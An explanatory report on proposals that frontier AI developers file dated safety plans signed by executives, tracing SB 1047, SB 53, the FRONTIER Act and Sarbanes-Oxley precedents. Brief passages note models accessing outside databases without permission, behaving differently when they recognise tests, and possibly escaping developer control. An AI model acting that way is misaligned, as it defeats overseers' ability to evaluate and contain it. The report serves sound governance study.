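# Mandatory dated safety plans and executive certification for AI developers

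## What dated safety plans and executive certifications are

A rule on dated safety plans and executive certification requires companies that build the most capable AI models to file a plan with a public authority, stating which safety measures they will have in place and by when. A named senior executive at each company must sign a statement that the filing is true, and is legally responsible if it is false. The certification comes from securities law, which has required chief executives of US public companies to certify their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The plan has a more recent precedent in the safety policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023, which set out procedures but need not contain dates.

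### The companies and the risks

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check before it starts training, and they have tended to base it on computing power. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figure. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it. But a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can be certain what the model will be able to do.

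Heavier duties usually begin above another threshold, which is financial. In California it is annual revenue of more than $500 million. The federal bill has two upper tiers, which combine revenue with spending on AI development. The lower tier starts at $1 billion over three years and the higher at $10 billion. A duty to file and certify a plan fits the upper tiers best, because it presupposes a company too large for its chief executive to see everything firsthand.

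The rules aim at a narrow class of very bad outcomes. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the same term for larger harms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and the company deals with the statutory definition in separate documents. A drafter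 has to pick one meaning and keep to it, because the definition determines which safety measures belong in the plan.

Some of this was speculative until recently. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of California's implementation of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission.

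### From safety frameworks to dated plans

A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Some governments have since made these frameworks compulsory. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three US states that had passed such laws by August 2026.

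Most frameworks follow roughly the same steps. The developer imagines how a model could do severe harm, for example by guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes realistic. It tests its models and adds protections if one comes close to the threshold. Some protections guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Others limit what users can get the model to do. If the protections are not good enough, the developer is supposed to stop.

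AI developers' safety frameworks differ in strength. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the 12 frameworks that existed in December 2025. All 12 contained measures to limit misuse after release and some form of accountability, but only nine had capability thresholds and only eight had conditions for halting development.

The core of a typical framework is what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an if-then commitment. For example, if a model turns out to give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will apply tighter security and monitoring. This is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but it doesn't require the developer to check in advance whether the safeguards will be ready when they are needed. Suppose a model crosses the threshold in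 April and the necessary safeguard will take until September to build. The developer must then either break its commitment or hold the model back for five months while its competitors carry on.

A *dated safety plan* is a filed document in which an AI developer commits to having specific measures in place by set dates, or before its models reach a given capability.

- Framework: "Before release, we test every new model for its ability to help a novice build a biological weapon."
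- Dated plan: "By 1 March 2027, our filter for biological-weapons requests will block at least 95 percent of 2,000 test prompts that an outside laboratory has written and kept secret from us."

The framework sentence is about a habit. It stays true if the test is feeble, and it stays true if the model does alarmingly well on the test and the company releases it anyway. The sentence from the plan is about a state of affairs on a given day, and on 2 March somebody can find out whether it came about. (It does not follow that the filter is good. Attackers will write prompts that are not among the 2,000.)

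Each such promise is a *milestone*: one result, with a deadline and a stated way to tell whether the developer met it. If a plan promises "robust filters by 1 March" but doesn't say how to test them, whether the developer met the deadline is a matter of opinion. Some milestones are tied to capability instead of a date, such as "before any of our models can do X". These are attractive because a calendar date may turn out to be a year too late, but somebody has to decide when a model can do X, and that is usually the developer.

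The nearest real example is Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals with target dates. One goal, now archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was to have by 1 January 2027 an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company rewards for finding them. The test was to be a report comparing the two sets of findings, with Anthropic as the judge. Anthropic's policy describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and no executive certifies them under threat of a penalty.

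### Who vouches for what

An *executive certification* is a signed statement by a named senior officer, with legal consequences if it is false. It can cover the filing alone or also the company's *internal controls*, which are procedures to prevent or catch a particular kind of error or misconduct, such as a requirement that two people approve any access to the model weights. An officer who certifies the controls takes on much more responsibility, because she vouches for the procedures behind the filing as well as the facts in it.

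Three other instruments are easy to confuse with it.

| Instrument | Who makes the judgement | What it covers | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive certification | A senior officer of the company | The filing is true, or stated controls exist and work | The officer answers for a false statement |
| Outside audit | An independent firm | The company kept its promises, or its controls work | The auditor reports the failure |
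| Licence | A public authority | The company may train or release models | The company may not go ahead |
| Product certification | An authority, or people acting for it | One design meets a set standard | That product stays off the market |

In an executive certification, an executive vouches for her own company, but people in AI policy also use "certify" for assessments by outsiders. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* discusses proposals in which independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government, would compete to certify developers against safety outcomes that the state sets.

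Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside check in the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would undergo a yearly audit of whether they complied with their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to retain an IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate to the risk. A developer with a weak framework could pass the compliance audit every year. A certified plan has the same limit, because an executive can truthfully certify that the company met trivial milestones.

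A licence is a stronger requirement than a certified plan, because a company cannot act without a licence, whereas under a certified plan it still decides whether to release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would make the US Department of Energy responsible for approval before release. ARI reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was already regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified, which is a similar approval requirement without a published standard. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, an essay, ranks governance options by how much they constrain developers. It puts SB 53 at the disclosure end and argues for an authority that can block a release. A certified plan also belongs near the disclosure end, and anyone who thinks some models should never be released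 will find it insufficient on its own.

Product certification applies to the product, so a company can obtain it without its executives vouching for the product's safety. *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety*, by Sierra Blazer and Cary Coglianese (The Regulatory Review, 2019), examines the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Only lower-level engineers and managers at Boeing had taken part in certifying the aircraft as safe. The chief executive had to certify the company's accounts, under threat of criminal penalties, but had no such duty for the safety of its planes.

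### Why join a plan to a signature

SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

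The plan deals with part of this by making a promise that somebody can check. A prosecutor would struggle to show that "we apply mitigations proportionate to the risk" is false. With the test results, it would be much easier to show that a filter blocked 88 percent of the test prompts when the company had reported 95 percent.

The test results are inside the company, and quite possibly no senior executive has seen them. In a firm of several thousand people, the engineer who ran the test knows the result, her manager knows only that there was an issue, and the chief executive knows only that the safeguards team is making good progress. Not knowing more is comfortable for the chief executive until she has to sign a certification, which makes ignorance risky and gives her a reason to ask for the result first. She may also ask the head of safeguards to sign for it, a practice known as sub-certification.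 An auditor quoted by Blazer and Coglianese recalled that before Sarbanes-Oxley, people could easily say they had not been involved and had known nothing.

Dated plans and executive certifications are each weaker alone. An executive can sign a framework full of habits and intentions without asking anyone anything, because almost nothing they could discover would make it false. If nobody signs a plan, the company is still liable, but the shareholders pay the fines and any compensation after an accident. The Regulatory Review essay notes that this compensation does not come out of the chief executive's pocket. One version of SB 1047, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required an AI developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

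The argument is weaker if the law punishes only an executive who *knew* that the statement was false, because not asking would then still be a defence, and perhaps a better one than before. The argument therefore depends heavily on the *knowledge standard*, the rule about what a signatory must have known, or should have found out, to be liable.

A missed milestone is a different failure from a false certification. A company that misses a 1 March deadline and reports it has broken a promise, but its executive has signed nothing untrue, and the regulator has learned something useful. If the law treats a reported miss as harshly as a false certification, executives will have less reason to be honest and more reason to promise only what the company has already done.

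Blazer and Coglianese argue that chief executives can certify safety work without being able to judge its technical details, just as they certify accounts without checking every bookkeeping entry, because their job is to choose capable people, oversee the controls and set the tone. That seems right as far as it goes. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, finds in AI development the same conditions that preceded the accounting scandals: insiders who know more than outsiders, bad incentives, self-interested reporting and no external verification. These conditions are reasons to want a signature, but they do not establish that what the executive signs for can be measured. The comparison with accounting is weaker here, because accountants had agreed rules for measuring profit long before 2002, while Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one AI company's idea of a good risk assessment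 may be very different from another's.

### Two doubts, and the choices for a drafter

Requiring executives to sign may produce paperwork instead of safety, with staff assembling files to protect the signatory and leaving the models unchanged. Evidence on the existing frameworks does not settle whether this will happen. Bengio and colleagues judge the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

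The other doubt is whether anyone can measure what the company promises. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on the web page accompanying its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use. This doubt applies most to promises about what a model can or will do. It is much easier to establish whether two people must approve access to the weights.

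Anyone drafting the rule has to decide what can count as a milestone and whether the company or the regulator sets it. They also have to decide who signs the certification, how it is worded, and which knowledge standard applies. Somebody has to check the filing, and will need access to records, staff or the models themselves to do it. Finally, the drafter has to set the penalties for a company that meets a milestone late and for a person who signs a false certification.

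## What laws and proposals require of AI developers

The clearest requirement for an executive's signature was in SB 1047, a California bill that the Legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed a month later. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and relies on published safety frameworks. Most of the dates in these texts are deadlines for paperwork, such as a yearly review, and a company can meet them without having any particular safeguard.

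| Text | Plan or framework | Dates | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of 3 July 2024 | Safety protocol, sent to a new state office | Yearly review and certification | Chief technology officer or someone more senior, under penalty of perjury | The new office; outside auditors from 2028 |
| SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | Safety protocol, published with redactions and sent to the Attorney General | Yearly review and statement | The same officers, without the perjury penalty | Attorney General; outside auditors from 2026 |
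| SB 53 (California law) | Framework on the company's website; risk summaries sent to the state | Yearly review; summaries normally every three months | No signature in the official digest | Attorney General; no compulsory audit |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Framework sent to the EU's AI Office | Forecasts of when models will reach the next level of risk | The company, by joining the Code | AI Office; some outside evaluation |
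| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Framework on the company's website | Yearly review | No officer named in the clauses on the framework and its updates | Yearly outside audit; an IVO for the largest companies |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Progress reports | Deadlines for hiring auditors and for minimum control standards | The companies, by joining | A board committee; outside auditors |

### SB 1047: from perjury to a signed statement

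State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its first versions contained two certifications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes both. Before training a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone to make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that made the finding had to certify it under penalty of perjury, explain its basis and send it to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. A developer that could not make the finding had to adopt a list of safeguards and submit a yearly certification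 of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or a more senior officer.

The yearly certification covered what the company had done, while the safety determination could be a prediction about a model that did not yet exist. Within weeks, the state's chamber of commerce objected that developers could not practicably reach the certainty they would need for the determination, and that the bill exposed them to criminal liability (CalChamber, 2024). The objection was fair where the determination was a prediction. An executive can find out whether her staff ran a test, but in early 2024 nobody had a reliable way to tell what a model would be able to do before training it.

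Under the bill, a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. It is a useful precedent for getting companies to report their own failures, although it applied only to this one determination.

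Wiener and the committees then narrowed what a developer had to swear to. By 5 June the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) had replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. A developer could still claim an exemption from most duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model was not hazardous. Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The committee also added a compulsory outside audit from 2028.

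That left the yearly certification. The California Legislature's text of 3 July has the fullest version of it, and a drafter could reuse much of the wording. The officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of a model's first release and then every year for as long as the model remained in use. The filing had to contain:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause, with the outcome of the developer's own assessment;
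- an assessment of the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent those harms even if the company followed it;
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing behind the certification and contact details for any outsiders she relied on;
- the latest audit report.

The third item deals with executives who would rather not know. An executive who has read only a one-page memo from the safeguards team can still sign, but she has to record that this was all she read, and a regulator can then ask why she thought it was enough. The second item is also unusual, because it would have made a senior officer put in writing how a protocol might fail, which companies' lawyers would not normally encourage.

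The weakness of the July text is that the officer certified compliance with a whole section of the bill, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The officer was therefore swearing both to facts, such as that the company had a shutdown procedure, and to a contestable judgement that the remaining risk was reasonable. The Assembly committee had removed the prediction about untrained models, but the general wording brought back some of the difficulty. A drafter could avoid this by listing the facts that the officer certifies and leaving the judgement about risk to a separate document.

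By then the perjury clause had become one of the main targets of the campaign against the bill. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that the startup investor Y Combinator promoted the false idea that developers could go to jail merely for failing to foresee misuse of their software. A California prosecutor must show that the defendant willfully stated as true something they knew was false. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither harm caused by a model nor a wrong prediction about its performance would be perjury. The commentary adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a more serious worry that an ambitious prosecutor might use the clause against a company they disliked.

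Wiener removed the perjury penalty in mid-August. The press release announcing the change gave two reasons: opponents had misrepresented the provision, and a civil penalty was enough to deter anyone from lying to the government. Nathan Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, describes the legal effect in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amended bill required "statements" of compliance instead of "certifications", to be submitted to the Attorney General instead of the Frontier Model Division. The existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency applied to these statements.

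The California Legislature's final text of Wiener's bill kept the substance of executive certification but dropped the word "certification" and the threat of prison for perjury. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer still had to sign a statement every year and describe how they had verified compliance. The final text also moved the first outside audits from 2028 to 2026. Brookings judged that losing the perjury penalty might not make much difference because convictions are so rare.

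Other amendments probably weakened the certification requirement more. Under the July version, the Frontier Model Division had to review the certifications and publish a summary every year, and it could charge developers a fee to cover the cost. The August amendments abolished the division. Calvin lists the three most important duties that passed to another agency, and reviewing certifications is not among them. A prosecutor's office would have received the statements, but prosecutors usually start investigating after something has gone wrong.

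The amendments also limited civil penalties under the bill to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had pressed for this change. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reports that, in a letter of 23 July, the company proposed holding developers responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing the bill before any harm. Brookings called the change the most significant amendment and thought it greatly reduced the bill's protective power. The change matters a good deal for a certification rule, because yearly executive certification is meant to catch missing safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI still opposed the bill and told the newspaper that the amendments were "more about optics than substance".

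Some smaller edits affected what an executive could truthfully sign. The July version required the officer to specify "the nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might cause. The final version required "an assessment of" their nature and magnitude, which is easier to provide honestly because the officer vouches that the company made an assessment, not that the assessment is correct. The underlying duty also changed, from giving reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk to taking reasonable care to prevent it. Courts have applied the reasonable-care standard for centuries, and Brookings expected the change to reduce safety rigour and increase legal certainty.

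### How close SB 1047 came to a dated plan

Versions of SB 1047 from at least June onwards required the safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail that the developer or a third party could "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. This wording would be among the most useful in these texts to someone drafting a dated plan. The bill set deadlines for reporting an incident (72 hours) and for filing statements, but it did not require developers to commit to having a given safeguard working by a given date.

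The August amendments also let developers specify their tests later. Earlier versions required the protocol to identify, before training began, the specific tests and the results that would be good enough. The final version required a testing procedure before training, then a record of the specific tests and results before release, detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Calvin says this was because testing can be iterative and developers might not be able to specify the tests up front.

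Each milestone in a dated safety plan needs a test that the company has fixed in advance. Otherwise, the company can choose the test after seeing how the model performs. But a test fixed 18 months ahead may be obsolete by the deadline. The final text of SB 1047 avoided the risk of obsolete tests but left room for companies to choose tests after seeing results. A plan could instead fix the test in advance and let the company replace it, provided that the company publishes its reason before running the new test.

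### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. His reasons had little to do with the signatures the bill required.

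Newsom's veto message does not mention certification, perjury or the statement of compliance. He accepted that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The veto is therefore poor evidence that executive certification is politically impossible. There is stronger evidence that a perjury penalty is politically difficult, because its author withdrew it under pressure before the bill reached the governor.

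### SB 53 and the other laws in force

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, and Wiener wrote a new bill to carry out its recommendations. *CalCompute* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 makes developers publish how they manage the risk and lets them decide whether to release the model. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

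A large developer in California must publish its safety framework on its website. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it must review the framework every year and update it if necessary. The official summary of the law includes no requirement for target dates.

The requirement closest to a regular filing covers models that a company uses internally, possibly before anyone outside has seen them. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These submissions are confidential. A legislature that wanted dated plans could build on this channel, since companies already use it and the confidentiality would let them describe security measures that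 they could not safely publish.

As far as the Legislature's digest shows, nobody has to sign these documents personally. The digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists the framework, risk summaries, incident reports, civil penalties and whistleblower protection, but no certification by an officer. It also shows that the September version dropped the outside audits that the July committee had added. These would have checked every year whether each developer was following its own protocol, starting in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

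SB 53 relies on its ban on false statements to serve some of the purposes of a certification. The ban covers a developer's statements about its compliance with its framework, catastrophic risk from its models, and how it manages that risk. The bill's July version had no exception for honest error, but by September the ban exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

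To qualify for that exception, a company must have made the statement in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable. Suppose a company sincerely says that every request for access to its model weights needs two approvals, but nobody has looked at the access logs for a year. It has acted in good faith, but it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. SB 53 is stricter in this respect than the controversial perjury clause of 2024, since perjury requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. But SB 53 places the duty on the company, so executives have no personal reason to check the logs.

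New York's RAISE Act, as amended after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, closely follows California's law. It requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028, two years earlier than the date California considered and then abandoned.

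The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. A company that joins gives its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office. Where the framework divides a risk into tiers, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate does not commit the company to having safeguards ready by that date, but it would be a good starting point for a dated safety plan. If a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months, a regulator can reasonably ask which safeguards will be ready before then.

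### Proposals for certification and regular filing

Several proposals would add a certification or a fixed reporting cycle to the frameworks. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law requiring large developers to publish their frameworks and certify that they were complying with them. The company would make the certification, so it is closer to SB 53's ban on false statements than to SB 1047's signed statement. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* takes securities law as its model. ARI has proposed quarterly filings, the same schedule on which US public companies report to investors. A quarterly cycle suits a dated plan better than an annual cycle because frontier developers now release models every few weeks or months. Under annual reporting, a safeguard delayed in February could go unreported until the following January.

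### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *US HB9925* (2026) from the legislative tracker LegiScan. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

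The text that the House of Representatives received would require developers to write, publish and comply with a framework if they are in the $1 billion spending tier or above and have more than $50 million in revenue over three years. They would have to do so within a year of the act's passage or within 90 days of first qualifying, whichever is later. The required contents resemble California's and do not include when a safeguard will be ready. Developers would have to review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change, which would at least stop them from weakening a commitment quietly.

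The clauses on the framework and its updates do not name an officer to sign them. The bill relies instead on the yearly compliance audit and, for the top tier, the IVO's assessment. A company falls into that tier only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue over three years as well as the $10 billion in AI spending. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could therefore spend far more than $10 billion on frontier models and still avoid the IVO's assessment.

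A licensed assessor must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No executive could certify that as a fact, so it is sensible that the bill gives the question to an assessor. A drafter who wanted to add an officer's signature would do better to have the officer certify the company's compliance with its framework, which the yearly audit already covers.

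The FRONTIER Act uses the securities-law term *material weakness*. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the relevant "failure, deficiency, or material weakness" and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In securities law, a material weakness is a control failure serious enough that a significant misstatement could reasonably go uncaught. The Act's list of definitions does not include the term. It would be hard to say what counts as a material weakness in a filter for biological-weapons requests, for example, until somebody decides how much failure is tolerable.

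A regulator might be able to require dates, and perhaps signatures, without a new statute. The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year. Those regulations must "at a minimum" cover the contents listed in the bill, so they could require more. The Under Secretary could also prescribe "approaches, formats, and procedures" for reports and submissions. Requiring each framework to include a timetable looks like a modest use of the power to set minimum requirements. Making an executive personally liable would be a much bigger step, and a court might well want clearer authority from Congress.

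The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports to the Under Secretary and then enforce the reporting duties alongside the federal government, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). More people would then read the filings. The weak point of SB 1047 after its August amendments was that too few people would have read its filings.

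### The White House accord

The nearest deadlines fall under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and a group of AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Under the accord, a committee of each company's board reviews reports on its progress. The White House set out a timetable on 3 December, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

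Anyone with access to the contracts can find out on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But both milestones are for setting up oversight, and a company could meet them without changing any safeguard on a model. Review by a board committee brings senior people closer to the evidence than SB 53 does, but the directors do not certify the report under threat of a penalty. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may have no common standard to audit against for at least the first few weeks.

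## How executive certification works in securities law

Since August 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to sign statements every quarter about its report to investors and the procedures that produced it. SB 1047 would have required a similar signature. The Sarbanes-Oxley duty already applies to several companies that build frontier AI models.

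### From Enron and WorldCom to a signature

The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. It had used separate legal entities to keep debts and losses out of its published accounts. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded billions of dollars of running costs, mainly fees for using other companies' lines, as long-term investments. Companies spread the cost of an investment over many years, so the false entries turned losses into profits. Top executives at both companies said they had not known the accounts were wrong.

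WorldCom's entries plainly broke the accounting rules. Some of Enron's deals were harder to fault individually. The U.S. Congress was unsure whether the rules had allowed them, so the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) ordered a study of whether accepted accounting rules made the economics of such deals clear to investors. If executives had been required to certify only that they followed the rules, certification might have caught WorldCom's entries but missed some of Enron's deals.

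Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, 30 days to write the certification rules. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2002), the SEC issued them on 29 August 2002, the last day allowed.

### Section 302: what the two officers sign

Section 302 applies to every quarterly and annual report. Each officer certifies that:

1. she has reviewed the report;
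2. as far as she knows, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
3. as far as she knows, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results;
4. the two officers are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, have evaluated them and have published their conclusions;
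5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious control failures, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls;
6. the report says whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation, including any repairs.

A fact is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The third point does not mention accounting rules, and the SEC meant it to be broader than those rules. The SEC's final rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, treats "fairly present" as a standard of overall accuracy and completeness, so an officer cannot defend misleading accounts by showing that each entry was technically allowed.

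The words "as far as she knows" qualify the second and third points but not the fourth. An officer who signs false accounts can say that nobody told her. But she has also stated, in the fourth point, that she designed a system to keep her informed and checked that it worked. This is how section 302 deals with executives who avoid learning about problems, and it is probably the most useful drafting in the Act for anyone writing an AI rule.

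The Act uses only the term "internal controls", which the SEC divided into two overlapping kinds. *Disclosure controls* are procedures to ensure that whatever a company must disclose reaches its senior officers in time for them to decide what to publish, such as requiring the legal department to tell the chief financial officer about any major lawsuit within a day. *Internal control over financial reporting* consists of procedures that give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable, such as requiring two people to approve each large accounting entry.

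According to the law firm Dorsey (2002), the SEC left each company to develop its own disclosure controls but recommended a disclosure committee to judge which information is material. In addition to certifying the figures, the officers must publish their conclusion about these controls as of the end of each reporting period, under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Disclosure controls and procedures*.

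A *material weakness*, a term the FRONTIER Act borrows, is one or more failures in internal control over financial reporting that create a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if its accounts are accurate. A *significant deficiency* is a less serious failure that still deserves the attention of the people overseeing the accounts. The officers must report it to the auditors and the audit committee, but they do not normally have to disclose it to the public.

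Section 302 sets no penalty, and the SEC enforces it through civil proceedings. Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the two officers must repay any bonuses and share-sale profits from the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out. The section does not say that the misconduct has to be theirs, so they have a financial reason to look for misconduct by other people.

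### Section 906: the criminal certification

Section 906 requires a separate, shorter statement from the same two officers. They certify that the report fully complies with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's financial condition and results. This certification is not limited to what the officer knows, but the criminal penalties apply only to an officer who knew the report did not meet those requirements. The statute, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, sets two levels of criminal penalty.

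| What the officer did | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certified *knowing* that the report did not meet the requirements | $1 million | 10 years |
| *Willfully* certified, with the same knowledge | $5 million | 20 years |

The section does not define "willfully". In US criminal law it usually means that the person knew her conduct was unlawful. An officer who knows that the accounts are wrong but believes that the law allows her to sign them might fall under the lower level. There are probably few such officers, so the distinction mostly gives prosecutors discretion.

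Carelessness is not enough for either offence under section 906, although courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids an obvious truth as knowing it. A chief executive who merely failed to ask may still have violated section 302, because she certified that she had evaluated the controls.

### Section 404: the yearly assessment and the auditor

Section 404(a) requires management to publish an assessment of the company's internal control over financial reporting in each annual report, as of the last day of the financial year. SEC (2003) set out the details in a new rule, Item 308. Management may not call the controls effective if there is even one material weakness. There is no intermediate grade, which makes assessments easy to compare between companies but also gives managers a strong reason to classify a problem as less than a material weakness.

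Section 404(b) adds *auditor attestation*, in which the outside firm that audits the accounts gives its own opinion on the controls. Without it, executives alone would assess controls for which they are responsible, and a poor assessment would reflect badly on them.

Many companies are exempt from attestation. The exemption depends largely on *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Companies with a float below $75 million are exempt, as are those with a float below $700 million and annual revenue under $100 million. "Emerging growth companies", which have revenue under $1.235 billion, can be exempt for up to five years after listing. Any newly listed company can omit both management's assessment and the attestation from its first annual report.

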